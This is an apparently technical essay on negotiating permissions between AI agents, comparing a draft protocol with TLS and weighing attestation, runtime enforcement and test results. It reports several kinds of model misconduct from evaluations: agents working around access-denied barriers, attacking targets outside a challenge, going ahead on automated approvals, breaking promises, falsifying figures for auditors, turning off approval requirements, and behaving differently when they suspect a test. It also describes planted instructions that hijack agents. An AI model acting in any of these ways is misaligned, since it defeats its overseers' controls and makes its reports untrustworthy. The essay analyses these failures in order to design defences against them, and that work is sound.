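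### Three documents and a receipt

Suppose a research institute's agent wants to read a publisher's datasets. Under Somoza's protocol, each agent normally presents three signed documents.

- The manifest lists the permissions the agent is willing to use or grant, with limits on each. It also lists refusals, which are things the agent will not do. The draft calls each permission a "capability".
- The delegation chain shows who authorised the agent. The institute might authorise a department, which then authorises the agent, and nobody in the chain may pass on more than they received.
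- The provenance attestation describes how the operator built the software, which model and system prompt it uses, and the environment it runs in.

A fourth document, the session receipt, records what the two agents agreed.

The delegation rule needs some work, because the draft's own sample chain fails it when read literally. In that chain, an organisation gives a department the right to deploy agents and delegate to them, and the department then gives an agent the right to read data, a right the department had not received.

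Schwartz (2026) reviewed the first version on an IETF mailing list and saw no clear benefit in signing these documents separately, since HTTPS already authenticates the server they come from. Somoza adopted some of Schwartz's other suggestions but kept the signatures so that an auditor can check a stored copy long after the connection has closed.

### The four messages

The institute's agent starts the handshake, and both agents sign every message they send.

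1. HELLO lists the protocol versions that the institute's agent supports and the permissions it wants, such as "data-read" for 30 minutes. It also states a purpose and links to the agent's three documents, with a hash of each.
2. OFFER comes from the publisher's agent, which has checked those documents and worked out which terms the two sides share. The message sets out the terms in full and links to the publisher's own documents.
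3. ACCEPT repeats the terms to show that the institute's agent agrees.
4. RECEIPT records the terms and the hashes of all six documents. Both agents sign it, and either can publish it in a public log.

The institute's agent can reply to an offer with a counter-offer. Somoza allows at most two counter-offers, four round trips and 30 seconds. The basic handshake takes two round trips, so two counter-offers would presumably use up the other two. TLS has no counter-offers, but its terms are much simpler.

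Somoza estimates that a first handshake would take between half a second and a second and a half, or less than a third of a second if the agents already have each other's documents and an open connection. *The Cost of Saying Hello* (2026) cites figures from the developers of Agora, a system in which two language models negotiate a shared format for a task in free text. Each pair of agents uses thousands of tokens, orders of magnitude more than any structured handshake in the study.

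The purpose field doesn't limit the permissions an agent receives. An agent can state that it wants to summarise research papers, but no rule compares the permissions it requests with that purpose. The field might help an auditor later.

### Finding the overlap

The draft specifies how to combine the two sides' terms, so that any two correct programs get the same answer. In Somoza's worked example, one agent requests data-read and the other offers a narrower version of it.

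| Term | Requested | Offered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | read, list, search | read, list | read, list |
| Datasets | public, internal | public | public |
| Requests per minute | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Where data may reside | US, EU, Asia-Pacific | US, EU | US, EU |
| Effect on data | read only | read only | read only |
| Calls to outside services | listed destinations | forbidden | forbidden |
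| Maximum cost | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The agents keep only the items that appear on both their lists, use the lower of two numbers, and choose the stricter option where a setting has degrees of strictness. If they have no action, dataset or location in common, they drop the permission.

Both sides' preconditions apply, so if the institute's agent requires TLS 1.3 and the publisher's agent requires a person's approval, both requirements must be met. A refusal by either side, such as refusing data-read, overrides all other terms.

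This avoids the TLS dispute about whose preferences to follow, because neither side ranks anything. The institute's agent can also see both manifests, so it can check the publisher's calculation. A TLS client can't check how the server chose.

*MAGIQ* (2026) gives a similar job to a third party. Each agent has a policy listing which other agents it may contact and how often, and a central provider hands over contact details only if both agents' policies allow the connection. This is simpler for the agents, but they have to trust the provider.

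### Names for permissions and refusals

Two agents can agree on "data-read" only if they mean the same thing by it, so Somoza asks IANA to create six registries. One would list permissions, four would list the possible values of particular settings, and one would list categories of refusal. Adding an entry would require a published specification and expert review, much as it does for a cipher suite.

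The permissions registry would start with seven entries:

- reading data
- writing data
- executing a task
- using a generative model
- delegating to another agent
- starting a payment
- referring a request to a person

Each permission also comes with a link to its definition and a hash of that definition. If two agents use the same name but their hashes differ, they must treat the permissions as different and exclude both. Correcting a typo in a definition would therefore stop agents from agreeing until both had the new copy, but comparing hashes prevents the OAuth problem of one name meaning different things on different services. The draft currently lists all seven definitions as "TBD".

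The refusals are vaguer. An agent can refuse a named permission or a whole category, such as financial transactions, personal data or medical advice, but the draft has no rule for deciding which permissions belong to which category. Refusing financial transactions surely rules out starting a payment, but it is much less clear whether refusing personal data rules out reading a dataset that contains customers' names. Two programs that both follow the draft could handle that case differently. The draft's sample manifest even lists a refused category, "data_write", that is missing from the proposed registry.

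### Negotiating services instead of permissions

*Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, 2025) uses similar vocabulary for a different purpose. In that paper, a "capability" is a service that an agent can provide. The protocol has ten steps, from searching a directory of agents to updating the chosen agent's reputation after the work.

In their example, a legal agent needs a confidential contract translated from English to French within 24 hours. It finds four translation agents, opens secure sessions with the best candidates and chooses a government-certified one for its security, legal certification and price. The two agents then sign a commitment that covers accuracy, confidentiality and the deadline, and sets penalties for a breach.

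The legal agent checks signatures, certificates and "capability attestations", which are supposed to prove that a translator can deliver what it advertises. A signature can prove who made a promise, but it's hard to see how any cryptographic proof could show that the next translation will be accurate. Huang and colleagues also propose using monitored tests and past performance, which seem more useful for this, though they provide evidence rather than proof.

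The two protocols could work together. The legal agent could hire a translator through ACNBP and still need something like Somoza's protocol to stop the translator from keeping the contract or passing it to another agent.

### Why deleting a protection is worse

In TLS, an attacker who deletes a strong cipher suite from the client's list can leave the two sides with a weaker one. Permissions behave differently when two agents combine their lists. Let P₁ and P₂ be the actions each agent permits, R₁ and R₂ the actions each refuses, and C₁ and C₂ their preconditions. The agreed actions are

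(P₁ ∩ P₂) \ (R₁ ∪ R₂), subject to every precondition in C₁ ∪ C₂.

An action is permitted only if both sides list it, so deleting it from either list removes it from the agreement. But a refusal or precondition applies even if only one side lists it, and an attacker who deletes it from that list loosens the agreement.

Suppose the software company's coding agent is negotiating with its package supplier's agent. Both agents support searching, downloading and publishing, but the company's agent refuses to publish, and the supplier requires a person to approve each download.

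| What the attacker deletes | What the coding agent may do |
|---|---|
| nothing | search; download with approval |
| downloading, from either list | search |
| the refusal to publish | search; publish; download with approval |
| the approval requirement | search; download without approval |

Removing a limit on cost or speed, like removing a precondition, can only loosen the agreement, so protections like these need integrity checks the most. A missing protection is also harder to notice than a missing permission, because the task may go more smoothly without it, whereas an agent that lacks a permission usually fails at some part of its task and somebody investigates.

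Removing a permission can still make an agent less safe. One of Somoza's proposed permissions lets an agent refer a request to a person, and an attacker who deletes it may leave the agent with nobody to ask. An agent that can delete an old database table but can't create its replacement may also do more damage than one that can do both. So the permissions need integrity checks too, even though deleting one can't add an action to the agreement.

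Authorisation systems had this problem long before AI agents. *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2* (Blaze, 1999) describes a language in which one party authorises another, subject to conditions. An empty conditions field gives the lowest level of trust but a missing one gives the highest, so deleting a single line could remove every restriction. KeyNote guards against this in signed authorisations, where the signature covers all the text before it, including the conditions.

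A signature doesn't help when the requester itself leaves something out. Crampton and Morisset (2012) call this an attribute-hiding attack in *PTaCL*. In their example, company A lets its staff read a confidential file unless they also work for a competitor, company B. Somebody who works for both can get access by not mentioning B. Company A can reject requests that name no employer, but a request that names only A looks complete.

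Griesmayer and Morisset later built a tool that searches access policies for weaknesses of this kind. *Efficient extended ABAC evaluation* (Morisset, 2018) reports that several studies found flaws in how standard systems handle missing information. One remedy is to consider every possible value of the missing information before deciding. For agents, a simpler first step would be to require a signed value for every protection, even if it is "none", and to reject any manifest that leaves one out. This would catch omissions but not false statements.

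### How well does the draft protect its protections?

Somoza's draft protects well against an attacker on the network, who can't delete a refusal from a manifest without invalidating its signature and can't easily substitute another manifest because the messages contain hashes of the documents. The draft also makes some protections mandatory fields, so every permission must state its effect on data, whether the agent may call outside services or other agents, how long it may keep information, and its maximum cost and duration.

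Other protections, including request rate limits and human approval requirements, are optional. The draft has no rule for cases where only one side sets such a limit. It makes sense to apply the limit, but a programmer could ignore it or treat the mismatch as an error. A missing list of locations is also ambiguous because it could mean that data may go anywhere or nowhere.

The sample offer for data-read contains no preconditions, although the sample manifest has three for the same permission. Somoza may have shortened the example. But if a real offer left out preconditions that either side had set, the receiving agent would have to recalculate the terms to notice.

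The delegation chain has a similar gap. Each link names the permissions it passes on, but has no field for refusals or preconditions. The software company can prevent its agent from making payments by never delegating that permission. But if it wants to allow payments only with a manager's approval, the chain gives it no standard way to make sure that requirement reaches the agent.

#### The version check

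An agent lists the versions it supports in HELLO, and the other agent must repeat that list in its signed OFFER. If an attacker deletes the newest version in transit, the repeated list will not match the original. The TLS transcript check uses the same principle, but OFFER repeats only the versions, not the rest of HELLO. For the requested permissions, the agents rely on HELLO's own signature and on checking the terms before they accept.

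The check works only if both agents use the protocol. If an attacker blocks the handshake and the first agent continues without one, there is no OFFER to compare, much as there is no encryption to check when a mail server falls back to plaintext after STARTTLS fails. An agent's own minimum requirements must therefore rule out working without an agreement.

The other agent may also be the attacker. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that when agents negotiate how to communicate, a hostile one can claim a compatibility problem to get a less secure format accepted. In Somoza's protocol, a hostile agent could claim to support only an old version and still repeat the honest agent's list correctly. The check would pass because nobody altered a message. The honest agent can protect itself only by refusing old versions it considers unsafe.

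#### Optional attestation

The provenance attestation has three optional parts, covering the build, the model and the runtime environment. Somoza considers an agent that supplies only the build part more trustworthy than one that supplies none, and less trustworthy than one that supplies all three. This ranking seems reasonable, but it doesn't specify when the other agent should refuse.

The operator who writes a signed attestation can leave parts out, even though a network attacker can't remove them after signing. The publisher can make provenance a precondition, but the sample manifest sets this precondition only to "required". An attestation that describes only how the operator built the software might satisfy it without describing the model or its prompt. A publisher that cares which model will read its data should explicitly require the attestation to identify the model, and refuse agents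 that leave this out.

### A sketch with three bundles

Somoza designed the protocol for agents that belong to different organisations. A company that only needs to set terms for its own coding agent could use permission bundles with fixed names and meanings, which would be closer to cipher suites. The three bundles below are illustrative and do not come from any existing registry.

| | READ_ONLY | PROJECT_EDIT | NETWORK_WITH_APPROVAL |
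|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | read | read and edit | read and edit |
| Commands | none | run the tests | run the tests, install packages |
| Network | blocked | blocked | a person approves each destination |
| Stored passwords | hidden | hidden | hidden |

The agent would send a list of the bundles it can work with, in order of preference. The deployer's runtime would remove any bundle looser than the deployer's floor, then choose from the rest. Suppose the agent is fixing the failing test and prefers NETWORK_WITH_APPROVAL, then PROJECT_EDIT, then READ_ONLY. The deployer prefers PROJECT_EDIT, then NETWORK_WITH_APPROVAL, and puts READ_ONLY last because the agent can't fix anything with it.

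| Loosest bundle the deployer accepts | Result in the agent's order | Result in the deployer's order |
|---|---|---|
| NETWORK_WITH_APPROVAL | NETWORK_WITH_APPROVAL | PROJECT_EDIT |
| PROJECT_EDIT | PROJECT_EDIT | PROJECT_EDIT |
| READ_ONLY | READ_ONLY | READ_ONLY |

The order matters only in the first row, where the deployer would accept either of the two looser bundles. Letting the deployer decide corresponds to server preference in TLS. A TLS server with only strong suites enabled can safely follow the client's order, because the choice affects little besides speed. The coding agent may also know something useful, such as that a package is missing. But a looser bundle adds some risk even when the deployer accepts it, and the deployer answers for any damage. The deployer's order should therefore decide, with the agent's order treated as advice.

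In this example, the agent would start with PROJECT_EDIT. If it couldn't run the test without the missing package, it would stop and explain why. The deployer could then start a new session with NETWORK_WITH_APPROVAL or have a person install the package. If the agent had not listed any bundle the deployer accepts, the runtime would refuse to start it, as a TLS server refuses a client with no acceptable suite.

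Bundles help with the deletion problem because each name includes its protections. An attacker can't quietly remove the approval requirement from NETWORK_WITH_APPROVAL if both sides already have the definition. But an attacker could still delete a whole bundle from the agent's list, as with cipher suites in TLS. Deleting PROJECT_EDIT would make the deployer in the first row choose NETWORK_WITH_APPROVAL. The two sides would therefore still need to compare what they sent and received, and the deployer would need a sensible floor.

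### What bundles lose

The three bundles in this example can be ranked from strict to loose, but adding others could make that impossible. Suppose a fourth bundle lets an agent read every document in the company but edit nothing. It is neither stricter nor looser than PROJECT_EDIT, because it exposes more information but allows less damage. One bundle is clearly stricter than another only if it permits nothing the other forbids and keeps all of the other's protections. Many pairs will fail that test, so in practice a deployer's floor would have to be a list of acceptable bundles.

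Somoza avoids this by ranking the values of each setting separately and taking the stricter value for each. The drawback is that this allows many possible results. The four settings with their own registries have 4, 3, 3 and 3 values, which makes 108 combinations before counting any actions, datasets or limits. Nobody is likely to test them all with a real agent, whereas the designers of three bundles could test each one thoroughly.

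Tasks also vary more than connections do. A browser needs about the same protection from TLS whether its user is reading the news or paying a bill. A coding agent and an agent that books travel need different permissions, and even two coding tasks may need access to different folders and websites. So a registry would need either many bundles or broad ones that give most agents more access than they need.

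The registry could leave some details open, so that PROJECT_EDIT fixes the rules and the deployer chooses the folder. That would keep the list short, but it could repeat the problem with DHE in TLS 1.2, where the cipher suites didn't name the primes. A deployer who set the project folder to the whole disk would still be using PROJECT_EDIT, though the name would be badly misleading.

Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. An agent can leak a customer database only if it can both read the database and send data out. If it has both permissions, an instruction hidden in a web page could cause a leak. Bundles have an advantage here because experts can look for such combinations before they approve a bundle's name, whereas a rule that treats each setting separately will not find them.

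However, the experts can check only what is inside the bundle. They can't know that a deployer has also given the agent a token for the company's email account, which may be another way to send data out. An agent might also save notes during a READ_ONLY session and still have them in a later session with network access. Somoza's setting for how long an agent may keep information would help with the notes if the runtime enforced it. The deployer has to deal with the email account by considering all the agent's permissions together, including those from outside the handshake.

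### Keeping the settings out of the agent's reach

With PROJECT_EDIT, the coding agent may change any file in the project. If the runtime reads its settings from a file in the project folder, the agent can edit that file to give itself network access. It might do so because of a planted instruction, or because it treats the blocked connection as a fault to fix so the test can pass. The signatures on the original agreement would still be valid, but the runtime would no longer be applying that agreement.

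KeyNote allows unsigned rules, but Blaze notes that these are safe only where the system can trust that nobody has altered them. An agent that can edit such a rule could turn a limited authorisation into a full one just by deleting its conditions field.

The deployer should therefore store the settings where the agent can't write to them. The same restriction has to cover every command the agent runs, or it could write a script that changes the settings. The agent also shouldn't hold the key that signs its manifest, because it could then issue a new manifest without the refusals. Somoza acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce an agreement by itself and requires separate enforcement for high-stakes work. One recommended method is a proxy that checks every outgoing call against the agreed terms.

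The agent could still be free to give up permissions partway through a session, such as network access once it has the missing package, because this can't add to what it is allowed to do. Adding a permission or removing a protection should require the deployer's consent and a new session, just as a TLS 1.3 client has to open a new connection to change its cipher suite.

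## Can a deployer rely on an agreement with a model whose values are unverified?

A deployer can rely on most terms of an agreement only as far as something outside the model ensures they are kept. The runtime can enforce some terms, and attestation can support others. The rest depend on the model's disposition, which tests currently reveal only in part. TLS largely avoids this problem because its designers could make three assumptions about the two parties that fit agents much less well.

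### Why TLS works between strangers

A browser can safely agree on a cipher suite with a server it has never contacted before. This depends on three premises:

1. Nobody has compromised the browser or the server.
2. Both sides usually want strong protection.
3. A party that doesn't run the agreed algorithms can't complete the exchange.

The first premise is an explicit convention among protocol designers. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network but has not compromised the computers at either end. They call protection against a compromised endpoint "extraordinarily difficult", though a protocol can limit the damage, for example through forward secrecy.

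The second premise is that both parties have an incentive to keep the connection secure. A shop and its customer may disagree about speed or support for old devices, but both lose if a thief reads the customer's card number.

The third premise follows from how encryption works. If a server agrees to AES-128-GCM and then uses a different cipher, the browser can't decrypt the next message, so the connection fails. The Finished check catches mismatched keys in a similar way, as Packt's *13.3 Finished message* explains. The term is self-enforcing because a server that breaks it gets no connection, so the browser doesn't have to trust the server's promise to use AES.

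TLS does not enforce everything its users rely on. In an ephemeral key exchange, the server should discard its secret number b afterwards. A server that saves b to disk still computes the right key, so the handshake completes normally and the browser can't tell that b was kept.

TLS also doesn't guarantee that the server is benevolent. None of the aims Rescorla sets for the protocol requires it, so a fraudulent shop can use TLS correctly. Even a verified identity doesn't settle what someone may do. Rescorla and Korver give the example of a company whose web server trusts certificates from two of its departments but gives each department's certificate holders access to different pages.

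### Testing the premises on an agent

An attacker can compromise an agent without touching its software by planting an instruction in a file it reads. The agent's signing key and documents remain valid. Somoza lists this attack among the threats to Agent Trust Negotiation. A model might also have an unacceptable disposition without any attacker. An IETF draft by Arkko argues that protocol designers should consider endpoints that are malicious or "whose interests simply do not align with the interests of the users". Arkko was writing about the internet in general, but the description also covers an agent with unverified values.

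The second premise holds in part. The deployer wants the failing test fixed, and the model's training favours finishing the task. But a restriction can get in the way of finishing, which gives the agent a reason to evade it that a browser doesn't have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes workplace tasks in which the agent meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off other safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many attempts.

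The third premise fails for most permissions. An agent that promises to stay out of a folder can still open it and read the files, and doing so may even help its work. A deployer can sometimes make the premise hold by encrypting the folder and withholding the key. The agent then can't read the files, but the protection comes from the missing key and would work without an agreement.

### Three kinds of terms

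It helps to sort the terms of an agreement by what makes them hold.

| Kind of term | Examples | What makes it hold | What the agreement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable | no network access; a spending limit of $5 | the runtime | advance notice to the agent and a record of the limit |
| Attestable | a named model is running; a named system prompt is in place | signed evidence from outside the model | the acceptable values, and what happens if they change |
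| Dispositional | the agent reports its mistakes; it asks when instructions are unclear | the model's disposition | a clear instruction and a standard for judging the result |

For network access, the agreement adds little security, because the runtime blocks the connection whether or not the agent agreed. But an agent that knows about the block can look for a local copy of a package instead of retrying the download. If it knows its spending limit, it can choose a cheaper method at the start. The record of the agreement also lets the deployer check that the runtime applied the right settings. Enforcement can still be incomplete, because a runtime can count the payments it makes for the agent but may miss the bill for a cloud server that the agent left running.

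Attestation can show which model is running, but somebody still has to decide which models are acceptable. The agreement can list them and require the session to end if the model changes. It can do the same for the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model.

A promise to report mistakes is hard to check, because an agent that conceals a mistake may produce the same final message as one that made none. A promise to ask about unclear instructions depends on the model noticing that they are unclear. In both cases the agreement works mainly as an instruction, and the deployer has to hope that the model follows it.

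Deployers can often replace a term that depends on the agent's disposition with one that the runtime enforces. They don't need the agent to promise not to misuse stored passwords if the runtime hides the passwords from it. Nor do they need the agent's honest report that the tests passed if the runtime runs the tests itself and sends the result directly to a person. Some terms can't be replaced this way. For example, no runtime can check in general that an agent told the user about everything that mattered.

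### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets one computer give another signed evidence about the software it is running. Suppose the publisher from the earlier example will release its datasets only to a research agent that runs a particular model. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the roles in such a check for the IETF. Applied to the publisher's case, one version would go as follows:

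1. The publisher uses a verifier, a service that it trusts to judge the evidence. The verifier sends the institute's computer a nonce, which is an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
2. A protected part of the institute's computer measures the software outside it. For example, it could hash the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), the system prompt and the runtime.
3. The protected part signs these measurements together with the nonce. The signed result is the evidence.
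4. The verifier checks the signature. It relies on an endorsement, usually from the hardware's manufacturer, that the protected part measures and signs honestly.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, such as the hash that the model's developer published.
6. The verifier sends a signed result to the publisher, which applies its own policy and decides whether to release the data.

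The software being examined must not be able to give false information to the component that measures it. Computers can prevent this by measuring software in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the computer, that program measures the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can measure an application. No earlier layer measures the first one, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's claims about it.

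The nonce shows that the computer signed the evidence after the verifier asked, so the institute can't reuse last month's evidence. But the software could change a moment later. Somoza warns that an attestation doesn't prove the agent is still running the code the attestation described, and recommends short validity periods with repeated checks.

The institute may not want to reveal its system prompt. Birkholz and colleagues note that evidence often exposes a lot about a machine and its users, but the verifier's result can be much more general. A verifier that both organisations trust could examine the prompt and tell the publisher only that it meets the agreed policy.

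Machine-learning companies can already use attestation to protect their models from customers. In one use case Birkholz and colleagues describe, a manufacturer checks a customer's device before sending it a model, so that the customer can't copy the model. The customer learns nothing from this check about how the model behaves.

### Why a hash of the weights doesn't reveal values

Let w be the weights of the model that is running and w₀ the weights of the model that the developer tested. If attestation shows that

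H(w) = H(w₀),

where H is a secure hash function, then the publisher can conclude that w = w₀. It has the right model. But the hash carries no information about what the model will do. If someone changed a single weight, the hash would look completely different even if the behaviour stayed the same, and a harmful change would produce a hash that looked no more suspicious than a harmless one.

The name of a cipher suite is much more informative than the name of a model, because every correct implementation of a cipher such as AES follows the same public specification, and models have no comparable specification. A model's weights determine how it responds to each input, but nobody can work out its values by reading them. The publisher therefore needs separate evidence about how the model behaves, mostly from tests.

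The hash is still valuable because it connects those tests to the model in use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, compared GPT-5 with a "helpful-only" version of the same model in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*. Across 24 test environments, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46% of runs and the helpful-only version in 28.36%. If an operator advertised GPT-5 but ran the helpful-only version, attestation would expose the switch.

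A model's behavior also depends on its prompt. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5 falsified measurements in about 3% of runs when the prompt gave it an ordinary goal, and in 21% when the prompt added that nothing else mattered. Attestation would have to cover the prompt as well as the weights to detect that difference, but the model also reads users' messages, files and web pages that nobody could have measured before the session began.

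### What does a written promise change?

Writing a term down can greatly change a model's behaviour even when nothing enforces the term. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the rules more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

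The explicit rule removed about 97% of the violations. A working network block would have prevented the remaining two. The institute isn't sure how far these rates apply to real work, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated.

OpenAI tested a broader rule, a confirmation policy that specifies when the model should stop and get the user's approval. The test tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

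| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol much more than Astra, which already behaved better without it, perhaps because written terms mainly correct a model's mistaken guesses about what the deployer would allow. They seem to do less to prevent the failures that remain once the model guesses well, and Astra's rate of data leaks didn't fall at all.

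Asking for approval is not always enough either. In the hacking challenges, Astra often asked the user's permission for certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the replies as automated.

A model can also break an explicit promise. Apollo found that GPT-5 sometimes promised never to use a forbidden tool and then used it, which is very close to breaking a permission agreement. In the test with falsified measurements, an honest report to an auditor could have led regulators to shut the organisation down. When GPT-5 gave the auditor a false figure, it usually repeated the figure when questioned.

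Giving a reason for a term may make a model more likely to follow it. In another of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, Apollo found no cases in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. This evidence comes from one artificial task, but including reasons in an agreement takes almost no effort.

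### How far do tests reveal a model's disposition?

Tests can show that a model is capable of breaking a promise more easily than they can show that it will keep one. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, explain why with some simple notation. Let P_T be the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions and P_D the rate in ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

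ED = P_T − P_D.

In an invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the deployer would accept a rate of up to 10% in use. If the model schemes less when conditions look like a test, so that ED = −0.20, its rate in use is P_D = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, even though it passed the test. The rate in use can therefore depend heavily on ED, which the test score doesn't include.

Running more tests doesn't solve this if the evaluator reports only an average. One model might always behave well in test-like conditions and never in deployment-like ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. If the evaluator mixes the two conditions equally, both models score 50%, though ED is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The evaluator has to score the two conditions separately and compare them, and the deployment-like cases have to be realistic enough that the model behaves as it would in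 deployment.

Realistic test cases are becoming harder to make. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from records of ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked directly, the results show how well models can recognise tests, but not how often they think about it unprompted or act on it.

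Evaluators also check whether models bring up the possibility of being tested without prompting. In 2025, Apollo found that GPT-5 reasoned about being in an alignment test in 14% of runs. In 2026, it found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The tests and definitions differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Apollo had three days for the later tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

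Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic adds that awareness of being tested doesn't always appear in the model's written reasoning. An Anthropic study of models' internal activity, cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, found signs of this awareness in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

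How recognising a test affects behaviour is much less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of runs where it didn't. But suspicion of a test can also accompany unsafe behaviour. In one run, a model's reasoning first suggested that the test might call for a refusal, then that it probably called for completing the task, and the model went ahead.

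Studies that manipulate a model's awareness of being tested have also had mixed results. According to the review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one study found that changing this awareness inside the model altered safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Another found that adding it to or removing it from the written reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers. Apollo has also retracted its earlier view that GPT-5 behaved better when it recognised a test, because the apparent link came from differences between test environments. Within most environments, there was no consistent relationship.

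A deployer therefore can't correct a test score by subtracting a standard amount. The true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one, and the difference probably varies with the model and the task.

Replaying real work gives better evidence. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have continued them. An automated monitor found 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, a rate of 0.063%, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation was a good but imperfect imitation of real use, since Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

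A company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would expect about six such actions daily at Astra's rate. In one case OpenAI describes, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra enabled every action available through the helper's connections, turned off approval for individual actions and put it into service. A runtime that let only the deployer change permissions would have prevented this, whatever the model's disposition.

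Even developers remain uncertain about their models, which they can examine far more closely than a deployer can. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less information about misbehaviour than Sol's did. Monitoring still helps, but a deployer can't assume it will reveal every time a model breaks an agreement.

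Test results seem good enough to help a deployer choose between models and identify terms that need enforcement, but they are a weak basis for relying on a dispositional term when a single violation would be serious.

### Can signed records make up for this?

People often make agreements with others whose values they can't verify. A company doesn't need to know a contractor's character if it can discover a breach and make the contractor pay for it. Signed records might let deployers treat agents the same way.

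Somoza's protocol is meant to provide evidence that others can use to revoke an agent's access, enforce a contract or go to court. The draft explicitly excludes attestation of behaviour, and Somoza accepts that an agent can sign a refusal to make payments and then make a payment anyway. The evidence should make violations "expensive and discoverable", though not impossible. Somoza compares the protocol to certificate transparency, a system of public logs that can't stop an authority from issuing a false website certificate but makes it hard to do so unnoticed.

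This is a good argument for keeping records, particularly for harms that money can repair. But it holds only if the violation leaves a trace, the signature stands up to a challenge, and the cost falls on somebody who can prevent the next violation.

An unauthorised payment appears on a bank statement, which somebody can compare with the signed refusal, but an unreported mistake may leave nothing to check. Even ordinary records are often missing, since Zheng and Zhang found that none of the agent protocols they reviewed required a comprehensive audit trail. MCP, for example, made logging optional. The deployer would then have a signed receipt of what the agent had promised, but might have no record of what it did.

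A signature can also be hard to use as proof. Rescorla and Korver note that a signer can claim that somebody stole the private key, and the other party then needs reliable timestamps and old records of which keys were valid to rebut the claim. They also warn that one party may trick the other into signing something different from what it thinks it is signing. Such a trick is easier to allege when an agent signs, because a model reads text from the other side before it accepts. An operator could claim, perhaps truthfully, that hidden instructions in that text manipulated its agent.

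The third condition raises the question of who bears the penalty when a model violates the agreement. Somoza lists revocation, financial penalties, legal action and damage to reputation. A model has no money and can't be a defendant, so a fine or a lawsuit would have to fall on a person or organisation, most likely the operator. That can still work well, because an operator that expects to pay for violations has a reason to make its runtime stricter, switch to a better model or stop offering the service.

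Revocation affects the agent more directly because the agent loses access. But the operator might start the same model again under a new identity, and the draft leaves it to other systems to share reputations. The prospect of revocation might also influence a model's behavior, but only if the model is disposed to take it into account. A model that behaved well only because it expected to be caught misbehaving would be unreliable wherever detection seemed unlikely.

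Records also can't undo the damage. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of a database, proof that it had promised not to will help in court but won't restore the data. The deployer needs to block such actions or make a backup before the agent starts.

### The deployer's own agent and somebody else's

The terms a deployer can enforce depend on who controls the runtime. The software company runs its own coding agent, so it can block the agent's network access directly. The publisher doesn't run the research institute's agent, so if the institute promises to keep that agent off the network, the publisher can at best get an attestation that the promise is being kept.

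| Term | Deployer's own agent | Another organisation's agent |
|---|---|---|
| No network access beyond the task | the deployer's runtime blocks it | attestation of the other runtime's settings |
| Read only certain data | the deployer's runtime limits it | the data owner's server limits it |
| A named model is running | the deployer's own check, or the vendor's word or attestation | attestation |
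| Delete the data after 30 days | the deployer deletes it | the other organisation's promise |
| Report mistakes | the model's disposition | the model's disposition and its operator's willingness to pass the report on |

A deployer has a lot of control over its own agent but gains little from a signed promise by the agent. The deployer is responsible for what the agent does, so if the coding agent breaks its agreement and deletes customers' files, the deployer can't pass their claims on to the model. It may have a contract with the model's developer or the runtime's vendor, but that is a separate agreement between organisations. The terms the deployer gives the agent are useful as runtime settings and instructions for the model.

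If the vendor hosts the model, the company can't hash the weights itself. It has to accept the vendor's statement about which model is answering, or ask for attestation from the vendor's machines.

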